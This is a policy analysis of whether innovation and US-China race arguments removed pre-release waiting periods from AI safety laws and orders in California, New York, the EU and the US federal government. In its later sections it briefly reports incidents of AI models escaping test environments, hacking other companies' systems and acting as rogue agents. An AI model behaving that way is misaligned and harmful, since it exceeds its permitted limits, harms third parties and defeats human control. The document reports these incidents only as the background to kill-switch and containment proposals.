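A ban like this could keep a dangerous model off the market forever, whereas a 30-day wait only postpones its release. But the ban doesn't delay safe models, so the complaint that users lose something with every day of waiting doesn't apply to it. Developers worried instead that they might release a model in good faith and learn in court that a judge considered the risk unreasonable.

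The bill changed a lot between April and August, and some of the changes were not in the industry's favour. In the summer the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed to remove an exemption for models that developers judged low-risk and to require outside audits from 2028. The final text brought the audits forward to 2026.

Other changes weakened the bill. They removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty, and required developers only to take "reasonable care" against critical harm rather than provide "reasonable assurance". *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article named after the bill, says Wiener made the August amendments in response to industry advice. Anthropic had asked the state in July to drop the Division and focus on punishing developers whose carelessness led to a catastrophe.

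Cost could also explain why the amendments removed the Division. They came out of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which considers what bills cost the state, and a new office needs staff. The final bill gave some of the Division's work to a nine-member board inside an existing agency.

### Why did Newsom veto SB 1047?

The legislature passed the bill in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. CalMatters reports that he thought the bill would curtail innovation. But according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*, his main objection was that it covered all large models, regardless of risk, instead of high-risk models of every size.

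Newsom wrote in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous as the largest ones, so a law about the largest could give the public a false sense of security, possibly at the expense of innovation.

*California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) names OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face among the bill's opponents, who said it threatened innovation and was technically infeasible. That August, OpenAI told Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle the national security risks of frontier models.

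Newsom adopted the first part of that argument but not the second. He wrote that California might well have to act without Congress and shouldn't wait for a catastrophe. Some opponents of the bill relied on the argument about a race with China, but his message didn't.

The innovation argument therefore influenced the veto, but it is hard to call it decisive, even for the bill as a whole. If Newsom believed the bill covered the wrong models, he had a reason to veto it even if compliance cost nothing. A cynic might think he chose the objection about scope because it sounded better than siding with the industry. The veto message doesn't settle his motive, and the veto doesn't show which provision he minded most, because it rejected all of them at once.

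### What did opponents get removed from SB 53?

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency. Wiener then expanded SB 53, which had covered whistleblowers and public computing power, to put that advice into law.

The bill never came close to a waiting period. It required a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new frontier model, so the developer could publish both on the same morning. The changes to SB 53 are still useful evidence, because legislators recorded why they made them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) attributes a long list of changes to a wish "to address opposition concerns". Among other things, the September version:

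- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million a year
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million
- took away the Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covered
- let developers keep risk assessments for internal models out of public reports, though they still had to send summaries to the state

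A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first serious violation could have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model that cost more than $100 million to train, that maximum would have been at least $10 million.

The opponents were mostly trade groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless the legislature amended it. Anthropic supported the bill.

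However, "opposition concerns" covers much more than innovation. Companies probably wanted to keep assessments of internal models private to protect trade secrets, which is unrelated to speed. In its July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described critics' argument that the evidence was too thin to justify safeguards that might stifle innovation, but it didn't link that argument to any of the September changes.

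According to CSIS, the audits weren't in the original bill, but were added in July 2025 and dropped from the final text. Their 2030 start date suggests that even supporters doubted there were enough qualified auditors yet. California seems to have agreed later that this was a problem, because in 2026 Newsom signed two laws to create a registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification.

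Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. His announcement (Governor of California, 2025) listed incident reports, whistleblower protection and fines among the law's main features. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the thinking behind the law in *Trust but Verify*. Regulating too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence and gives the state some means of checking it. Someone who accepts that reasoning could decide against a waiting period because the state doesn't yet know what it would test for, even if they weren't worried about China or a few weeks of lost sales.

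### Did anyone in California propose an objection window?

A proposed California ballot measure would create something close to a waiting period. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) describes a seven-member California AI Safety Commission that would review companies' notices of "AI capability expansions" and could delay the expansions in limited circumstances, subject to set timelines. The California Attorney General's summary, *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), confirms that companies would have to notify the commission before expanding a system's capabilities.

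The measure might cover more than releases, since a company can expand a system's capabilities without releasing it. The commission could fine a company up to 20% of its California revenue, and executives who wilfully broke certain rules could go to prison for two to six years.

The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the legislature on costs, estimated that the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly paid by the companies. It also made a cautious version of the innovation argument, saying that companies might respond by changing their research or investment in California, which would affect tax revenue, but that it was uncertain whether they would.

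The measure has not become law, but it isn't an example of a removed waiting period, because legislators had no chance to negotiate the delay out of it. Californians can support or reject a ballot measure only as a whole, both when petitions circulate and when they vote. Many people may have disliked the delay, but others may have disliked the prison sentences or never heard of the measure.

### Why did New York drop its ban on unsafe releases?

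New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed the most between passage and signature. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March 2025, and the legislature passed it in June.

The June version required a large developer to publish a safety protocol before releasing a frontier model. It also banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. As in SB 1047, the developer first decided whether the risk was unreasonable, and the Attorney General could sue if she disagreed. It did not require a fixed waiting period or an agency's approval before release.

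In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill if the legislature promised to amend it afterwards, as New York governors often do. The amendments removed the ban, replaced much of the bill's text with language close to SB 53's, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. According to CSIS, the signed text also omitted mandatory outside evaluation, which was in the first version of the bill and met fierce opposition.

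Hochul presented the result as a common standard with California. Matching California was a reason in itself and may have been enough. Companies pay less for lawyers when both states have the same rules, and California had just shown that its version could survive industry opposition and a sceptical governor.

The threat of federal action could also explain the deal, since a law that copied California's would at least not be the first target. In the summer of 2025, Congress considered, then dropped, a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In December, about a week before Hochul signed, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" ones.

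Hochul didn't give in on everything, though. According to CSIS, New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California's SB 53 normally allows 15 days. If she had cared only about matching California or avoiding a lawsuit, she would presumably have accepted the 15 days too.

Leading the Future, a political group funded by AI investors and executives, used the race argument against the RAISE Act, saying it would slow American progress and help China win. But the governor's stated reason was uniformity, and two other explanations are at least as good. For the ban on unsafe releases, the race argument meets neither of the last two conditions for being decisive.

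### What happened in Illinois?

Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws, as all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS finds that Illinois differs in one important way, by requiring third-party evaluation.

Illinois legislators faced the same arguments about innovation and China as legislators in California and New York. They also acted after Trump's December order, when the threat of a federal lawsuit was more serious than for most of 2025. They still adopted an outside evaluation duty that the other two states had dropped. The arguments were therefore not enough to block outside evaluation everywhere, and the outcomes in California and New York probably depended a good deal on local politics and on the governors.

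Michigan's H.B. 4668 would also require outside evaluation, but CSIS says the bill is not close to approval and might lose the requirement, as SB 53 did.

### When must a safety report reach the EU's AI Office?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, explains how a developer can comply. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies in another way. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version in July 2025.

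Under the final code, a developer gives the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and why it considers them acceptable by the time the model goes on the EU market. If a developer acting in good faith supplies a shorter report straight away, the office can allow it to send the full one up to 15 business days later. This extension favours a quick release, as the 30 days in SB 1047 did.

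The AI Act also requires an earlier notice to the Commission, within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 training operations or of the developer learning that it will. The notice may come months before release, while the model is still in training, but the developer doesn't have to stop and wait for an answer.

The innovation argument could have removed a waiting period only if an earlier draft had required the report a fixed number of days before release. The European dispute that CSIS describes was instead about whether developers should have to bring in outside evaluators.

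A waiting period would also have had a weak legal basis. The AI Act doesn't require the Commission to approve a general-purpose model before release. It lets the Commission investigate afterwards and, since August 2026, restrict a model or order its withdrawal. The code is meant to explain how to comply with the Act, so it could hardly add a 30-day hold that the Act left out. Even if a draft had contained such a hold, that legal problem would have been reason enough to delete it.

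In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the European Commission to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. That month Meta also refused to sign the code of practice, saying it would throttle the development of frontier models in Europe, although the code didn't delay any release.

### Why did nobody write a wait into these texts?

The arguments may have kept waiting periods out of even the first drafts. A legislator who expects a bill to fail if it includes a waiting period will leave the period out, so there will be no deleted clause to find. This kind of influence occurs in politics but is almost impossible to measure.

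However, Wiener wasn't especially cautious in 2024. His bill, SB 1047, required developers to be able to shut their models down, which CSIS calls one of its most controversial provisions and which went well beyond anything the EU had considered. The idea of stopping releases was also familiar, since OpenAI had advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. If Wiener had thought a 30-day wait was the best way to prevent a catastrophe, he probably wouldn't have left it out for fear of controversy.

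CSIS observes that the state bills that became law mirror existing industry practice, which suggests a simpler explanation. Frontier developers had been writing safety protocols and publishing test results for years, so legislators could require these practices. No leading developer routinely held every finished model for a fixed number of days. Anthropic's 14-day trial is the first close example, and it covers only use in AI research.

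States also have a practical reason to avoid waiting periods. A developer usually releases an online model to the whole country at once. If only California required a 30-day wait, the developer could delay Heron everywhere, which would invite a federal lawsuit, or release it only in the other states. A hacker in Nevada would then have Heron on the first day, while a hospital in Los Angeles couldn't use it to check its own systems. Duties to write protocols and report incidents don't cause this problem.

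### Did campaign money make the difference?

Leading the Future is a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, and its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In November 2025 it chose its first target, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan and had written the RAISE Act.

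The super PAC was formed too late to affect SB 1047, which had failed almost a year earlier, or the New York legislature's vote to pass the RAISE Act, which came two months earlier. It did attack Bores a month before Hochul signed the weaker version, and this may have influenced her, since she was facing re-election in 2026. But she already had other reasons to weaken the bill, California's new law and the threat from Washington, and both would have existed without the super PAC.

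It is also unclear whether Meta's spending influenced California's SB 53. In late August 2025, Meta announced a super PAC for state elections there, and on 5 September the legislature printed the narrower version of the bill. The timing looks suspicious, but trade groups had been asking for changes for months, and California legislators finish their bills every September.

It is also hard to tell from spending which argument persuaded anyone. Some ads against Bores were about his old job at Palantir, the data company, and its work for immigration authorities. A voter who turned against him for that reason hadn't rejected AI regulation and might never have heard of the RAISE Act. The result of a primary with several candidates is therefore weak evidence of whether people believe safety laws help China.

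Money can change a legislator's vote even when the innovation argument does not. One legislator might vote to weaken a bill because she is convinced it would slow useful research, and another because he fears a $10 million advertising campaign. Both would probably say they were protecting innovation, so their votes and speeches wouldn't show that the argument mattered only to the first.

Comparing similar legislators who faced different electoral threats would provide better evidence. If those in safe seats opposed a bill as often as those in close races, the argument would seem more important than the money. Private letters and dated drafts could also show who asked for a change and whether the change was made before the spending.

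The spending shows how much the companies cared about the outcome, but they were on both sides. Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Illinois adopted compulsory outside evaluation while Leading the Future was already active, so the group evidently couldn't block every law it might have disliked, even with a large budget.

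### What did California recommend in November 2026?

Newsom had changed his position considerably by September 2026, when he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules after a series of incidents with rogue AI agents. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including the shutdown requirement known as a kill switch. As recently as June, CSIS had written that the kill switch idea had lost traction.

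The resulting report came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), proposes that the state set minimum safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.

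Several of these powers go beyond SB 1047, which required developers to be able to shut a model down, whereas the new proposal would let officials order them to. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) lists further recommendations. Developers would have to report a critical incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies, so that auditors wouldn't depend on the goodwill of the firms they test. One auditor told the state Senate in October about "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies.

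Newsom's administration now gives the innovation argument less weight. In 2024 he warned that regulation might curtail innovation. In 2026 Nick Maduros, who runs the state agency that produced the report, said safety and innovation were "two sides of the same coin". New evidence is the most likely reason, since the governor's office cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in other companies' systems.

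Politics may also have helped. Newsom leaves office in January and is widely expected to run for president, and the report lets him attack Trump for leaving AI companies to police themselves. Recommending a power is also less politically risky for a governor than signing it into law.

None of the published recommendations is a waiting period. Independent testing could delay a release in practice, but it is unclear whether a developer would have to finish the tests first. If so, and if the auditor could refuse to pass the model, the requirement would be closer to licensing than to an objection window. A shutdown order would apply only after something has gone wrong.

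This omission is some of the best evidence about why state laws lack waiting periods. The panel was willing to recommend emergency shutdowns and limits on AI research, which threaten companies with far bigger losses than a month's delay, so the innovation argument is unlikely to be why it left out a 30-day wait. More likely, the panel thought that testing throughout development would catch more problems than a fixed pause at the end.

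Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) collected early reactions from supporters, some of whom wanted faster action. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers. Anthropic welcomed parts of the report. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the trade groups that narrowed SB 53 line by line have not yet had a new bill to try to narrow.

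## Did these arguments remove waiting periods from federal orders and bills?

The race argument came closest to removing a federal waiting period in May 2026, when President Trump postponed an executive order that asked developers to give the government new models 90 days before release. He said the order might weaken the US against China. The version he signed on 2 June asked for 30 days at most. But both versions were voluntary, and Trump had other reasons to change the order. In Congress, nobody appears to have removed a waiting period from a bill. The waiting period in Senator Warner's bill grew from 21 days in July to 45 in September, and most bills since then would let the government stop a dangerous model instead of making every developer wait.

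### What did the May draft ask developers to do?

The White House shared a draft of the executive order with companies late on Tuesday 19 May, two days before Trump planned to sign it. According to SiliconANGLE, developers would submit certain frontier models for federal review at least 90 days before release. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* describes a programme that would let the government study new models for 90 days.

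If 90 days was a minimum, a company that finished Heron on 1 March and took part couldn't have released it before 30 May. If 90 days was only the most the government could ask for, the company might have agreed on two weeks.

The Treasury Department would have run the programme, and the National Security Agency would have tested models in secret. Agencies would have had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for deciding which models to cover. Participating companies would also have given early access to operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and hospitals.

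Quartz reported that the draft would have required companies to take part, but SiliconANGLE and CyberScoop both describe it as voluntary. Kevin Hassett's earlier idea of requiring proof of safety before release had evidently disappeared by then. His remark was about a possible order, though, so it doesn't show that anyone deleted an approval requirement from a written draft.

Even a voluntary programme would have been more demanding for companies than earlier government testing. A former federal official told CyberScoop that the earlier tests involved "a lot of hand holding" from the companies, which explained what they expected a model to do. The official said the government now felt ready to take a model and test it without that help.

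### Why did Trump postpone the order?

On 21 May, hours before he was due to sign the order, Trump told reporters that he had postponed it because he "didn't like certain aspects of it". According to Quartz, he suggested that the order might weaken the US position against China and said it "could have been a blocker". He didn't say which aspects he disliked or how long a review he would accept.

SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, reports that several prominent people in the technology industry had opposed the order, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks. OpenAI reportedly supported it. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that develop large AI models, so they had commercial reasons to dislike a review, regardless of their views on competition with China.

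Politico also reported that expected absences from the ceremony contributed to Trump's decision. The White House had invited Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, but all three had indicated that they couldn't come. However, Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Jenner & Block write in *New AI Executive Order* that technology leaders had already assembled at the White House when the administration withdrew the draft. The two accounts could both be true if other executives attended.

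The review period fell from 90 days to 30 after Trump postponed a ceremony. Objections to the order itself explain that cut much better than empty seats do. Empty seats could explain only the postponement.

### What changed in the version he signed?

| Term | May draft, as reported | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Time for government review | 90 days, perhaps as a minimum | Up to 30 days |
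| What the review comes before | Public release | Release to trusted partners |
| How the government decides which models to cover | Classified benchmark | Classified benchmark |
| Early access for outsiders | Critical infrastructure operators | Trusted partners, chosen with the government |
| Government veto | None reported | None |

If SiliconANGLE's wording of the draft is right, the final order removed the minimum wait by changing "at least" 90 days to "up to" 30. That may matter more than the lower number, because a developer that takes part in the June programme can agree to one week, or to a single day.

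The 30 days also end at a different point. Cooper and colleagues say they come before a planned release to trusted partners, who may then have the model for some time before the public does. A developer could therefore give government testers less time than under the draft and still release its model publicly almost as late, but it would have more control over the public release date.

The signed text includes a clause that explicitly rules out mandatory licensing and preclearance for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. "Publication" presumably covers open weights. But the clause limits only what this order authorises, and ten days later the Commerce Department used a different law to restrict Fable 5.

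Companies might also find it risky to refuse a voluntary review. WilmerHale warns clients that the order's provisions could end up in procurement standards and contracts. Cooper and colleagues add that a developer that declines testing could face criticism if its model later harms national security. These risks make Trump's description of a voluntary programme as a possible "blocker" more understandable, although companies could legally have ignored it.

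### Was the race argument decisive for the June order?

As with the state bills, the argument can be decisive only if someone removed an existing waiting period. The May draft included a waiting period only for companies that chose to take part. If its 90 days was a minimum, Trump's June order removed the waiting period, because "up to 30 days" sets no minimum. If it was a maximum, the order only shortened the review.

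The best evidence that the race argument mattered is that Trump himself mentioned China, but he was explaining why he had postponed the order, not why the next version shortened the period to 30 days. Cooper and colleagues attribute the shorter period to apparent concerns in the White House and industry about allowing too much federal regulation of AI innovation. Someone could have those concerns without worrying about competition from China.

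The race argument was probably important here, but there isn't enough evidence to call it decisive. Trump had campaigned against AI regulation, people he listened to disliked the draft, and a 90-day review would have annoyed them for ordinary business reasons. He could easily have shortened the order for those reasons, without thinking about China.

The size of the cut does fit a moderate version of the argument. By CAISI's estimate of the US lead, the cut reduced the share of that lead at stake from almost half to about a sixth. Trump shortened the waiting period but kept the programme, which he should have scrapped if he thought that any delay would hand victory to China.

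### What happened to earlier federal texts?

Trump had already used the innovation argument to remove a federal AI rule in January 2025, when he revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The title of his replacement order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, makes his reason clear. Biden's order had required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government, but it had not required anyone to wait before a release.

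The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which proposed the review office in the Commerce Department, failed simply for lack of time. Senators Romney, Reed, Moran, King and Hassan introduced it on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended and its pending bills expired. Romney, the lead sponsor, retired at the same time. An outline that four of the senators had published that April went further and proposed that frontier developers obtain a licence before release. The sponsors put "American Dominance" in the bill's title, so they evidently didn't think that slowing a dangerous model conflicted with beating China.

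In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Biometric Update reports that it would create an evaluation programme in the Energy Department and make participation mandatory above a computing threshold. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill still requires testing, but it doesn't set a fixed number of days for the tests.

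Most bills in Congress fail, many without a hearing, and sponsors often introduce bills to start a discussion. That these two failed is therefore weak evidence that any argument defeated them. An opponent might have privately persuaded a committee chair that testing would help China, but the chair could also have ignored the bills because they were new, complicated and unlikely to pass.

### Why did Warner's 45-day bill stall?

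Warner's second bill is a better test because it contained a real waiting period and Ted Cruz publicly blocked it. Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which, as Belmore explains, fails if any senator objects.

Cruz cited the race with China, but he also complained about the new safety board's authority. That complaint alone would have been enough reason for a senator to object, and it would have been just as strong if Warner had removed the 45-day wait and kept the board.

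Cruz also had procedural reasons to object. Unanimous consent lets a bill skip a committee vote and a recorded vote of the whole Senate, so senators mostly use it for uncontroversial bills. Two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate that week. Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, which oversees the department that Warner wanted to put in charge, and was negotiating a rival bill. Few committee chairs in his position would let a competitor's bill through without a hearing.

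No one removed the 45-day wait either, because Cruz blocked the whole bill. Warner had more than doubled the wait since July, during a summer when Sacks and others were warning that the US could lose the AI race. As vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Warner presumably knows the arguments about China well.

### What stopped the talks between Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar?

Cruz's negotiations suggest that he doesn't think the race with China rules out government control over releases. The draft he was writing with Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar would have given the government power to block models. It would also have created a duty of care, requiring developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. According to Stan, the negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have.

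The talks moved slowly. Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated. He told Everett and Gold that the two parties hadn't agreed on the bill and that a committee could take it up only in the "lame duck" period, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January.

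The main public dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, a step many supporters of AI safety rules oppose.

That second issue had already caused trouble in the House. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state rules on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that safety groups criticised it immediately. Brad Carson, president of one of them, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed,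 but thought its effect on state laws would make it do more harm than good.

The two disputes, over whether government staff or private auditors should test a model and whether California should be able to add its own rules, are not mainly about delay. Senators who agreed completely about China could still disagree about both. The public accounts of the Senate talks don't mention a waiting period, so there was none for the race argument to remove.

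On the day Cruz stopped Warner's bill, AI executives signed an accord with the administration at the White House. Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting with leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. An agreement with the White House can give senators an excuse to leave the problem to the president, especially five weeks before an election, even though it can't take a waiting period out of a bill.

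### Do the newer House and Senate bills contain a wait?

On 23 July, House members introduced two bills that would let the government halt a model. One was the FRONTIER Act, from Obernolte, Trahan and others. It replaced their June draft, which focused on published safety plans and audits.

The anonymous analysis *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the July version as still mainly a "visibility bill", one that gives the government information about what companies are doing. But it adds emergency powers and limits the effect on state laws to three specific functions. The duties depend on a developer's size:

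- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has to publish transparency reports and report incidents.
- A "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, also has to register, publish a safety framework and have an independent audit every year.
- A "very large" developer also has to let an outside organisation assess whether its safety framework is good enough.

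The June draft reserved its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In July, the sponsors extended the bill to companies that were still losing money. A laboratory with $60 million in revenue that spent $1.5 billion on AI development would have avoided the heaviest duties under the June draft but counted as large in July.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, notes that the FRONTIER Act "licenses independent verification organizations". This licence is for the auditors, and developers don't need one to release a model.

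The other July bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, came from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a dangerous model. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, it would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. A company that ignored an emergency shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day, so 25 days of maximum fines would equal the $500 million revenue threshold.

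On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy, a Republican from Utah, said companies should be able to show that they had done their homework before their systems were widely used. A developer could do that without holding a finished model for a fixed number of days, for instance by letting evaluators work alongside its staff during training. The bill would also let states adopt stricter rules.

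Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, he said it would bring oversight to the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. Unlike the House bills, it would require licensing. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published in September, Schiff (2026) had already praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted to make it compulsory.

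These bills have therefore become stronger over time, as Warner's did. Applying the same test to each case gives these results:

| Case | Wait or approval in the earlier text | What happened to it | Was the race or innovation argument decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order | None, only reporting | Trump revoked the order | No, because there was no wait to remove |
| May draft and June order | 90 days for companies that took part | Trump signed a version with up to 30 days | Possibly, but other reasons could have been enough |
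| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Evaluation before deployment | The bill expired with the Congress | No |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Testing before release | Still in the bill, which hasn't passed | No |
| Warner's second bill | At least 45 days | Still in the bill, which Cruz blocked | No, because Cruz had another sufficient objection |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | None reported, only a power to block | Talks stalled | No |
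| FRONTIER Act | None, only a power to halt | The sponsors strengthened the bill | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None, only a power to halt | Not law | No |
| SAFE AI Act | None reported, only a power to halt | The sponsors are still seeking comments | No |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Schiff has just introduced it | No |

### Why do the bills prefer a power to halt?

The innovation argument may have influenced these bills without removing anything from them. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says regulation has to keep up with AI "without undermining American innovation". Trahan said in June that their earlier draft would meet the challenges of AI "without smothering American innovation". Sponsors who think this way have good reason to prefer an emergency power to a waiting period, because an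 emergency power doesn't delay models that nobody considers dangerous.

The emergency orders that Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes could suspend a model for a total of 135 days, so how much delay they avoid depends on how often the government uses them. If it suspended one new model in 50 for the full 135 days, the average delay would be 2.7 days per model. The average would reach the 21 days in Warner's first bill if the government suspended about one model in six, and the 45 days in his second if it suspended one in three.

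For the developer whose model the government stops, 135 days is much worse than 21. Nobody knows in advance which developer that will be, so all of them face some of the uncertainty that makes investors nervous. A halt can also come too late, especially once a model's weights are public, whereas a waiting period gives testers a chance to find the problem before release.

The bills' design may also reflect the type of incident that alarmed Congress. Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A model in a test environment may be far from release, and making the developer wait before selling it wouldn't keep it contained. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI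 and Hugging Face. Someone worried about that kind of escape would ask for better containment and a way to shut the model down, and might not think of a waiting period even if they had never heard the race argument.

### What weakened the race argument?

The race argument lost influence in 2026 mainly because the incidents made it easier to imagine the harms a waiting period could prevent. They gave people reason to doubt that losing the US lead would be worse than any of those harms, although they neither lengthened that lead nor slowed Chinese developers.

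The first shock was Mythos in April. Bullock describes a remarkable change afterwards in what Trump administration officials said and did, since they had dismissed national security concerns about AI for months. The former official who spoke to CyberScoop thought their earlier rhetoric had constrained them, because they had promised not to impose guardrails and now had no better word for what they wanted.

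The next came in July, when OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models. Cooper and colleagues had predicted on 8 June that a major AI-assisted breach would probably revive the debate over mandatory review. Lieu and Moran introduced their kill switch bill within days of the disclosure. They may have been working on it already, but the incident made the bill much easier to argue for.

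AI companies also changed what they asked for. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, reportedly supported the May 2026 draft order. SiliconANGLE reports that the White House gave the company permission to back state AI laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reproduces a policy paper in which OpenAI expects AI that speeds up its own development to increase competition between companies and between countries. Unlike Sacks, OpenAI treats this competition as a reason to build new institutions rather than avoid them.

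Anthropic went further in June, when its CEO, Amodei, proposed compulsory testing by independent auditors and a government power to block unsafe models before deployment, according to Leodex's *Anthropic CEO Amodei proposes government authority to block risky AI models*. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. The Office of Rep. Whitesides cites the statement as the reason for a bill that would have CAISI monitor how well AI systems can develop their successors.

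The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. It didn't ask the US to slow down alone, so a person could sign it and still accept most of the race argument. Some legislators also seem to combine the two views. In May, Beyer worried at a conference that if American weapons had a human in the loop and Chinese weapons didn't, the Chinese weapons would win "every time". Six months later he helped write the SAFE AI Act. He evidently thinks competition with China limits some safety rules but doesn't rule out a power to stop a dangerous model.

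The companies' requests for regulation made the argument harder to use in Congress. A senator who says that regulation will cripple American AI companies has to explain why some of those companies want it. Schiff wrote that he was glad the biggest ones were "clamoring for regulation". Opponents can reply that the leading companies want rules that keep smaller rivals out, but that is a separate objection that doesn't depend on China.

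Public opinion probably explains less of the change, because most Americans already favoured caution. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 72% of voters preferred slowing AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9% wanted faster development with fewer rules. Trump still postponed his order a year later. The pollsters asked about speed in general, however, and someone who wants AI to slow down might change their mind if told that China would not slow down.

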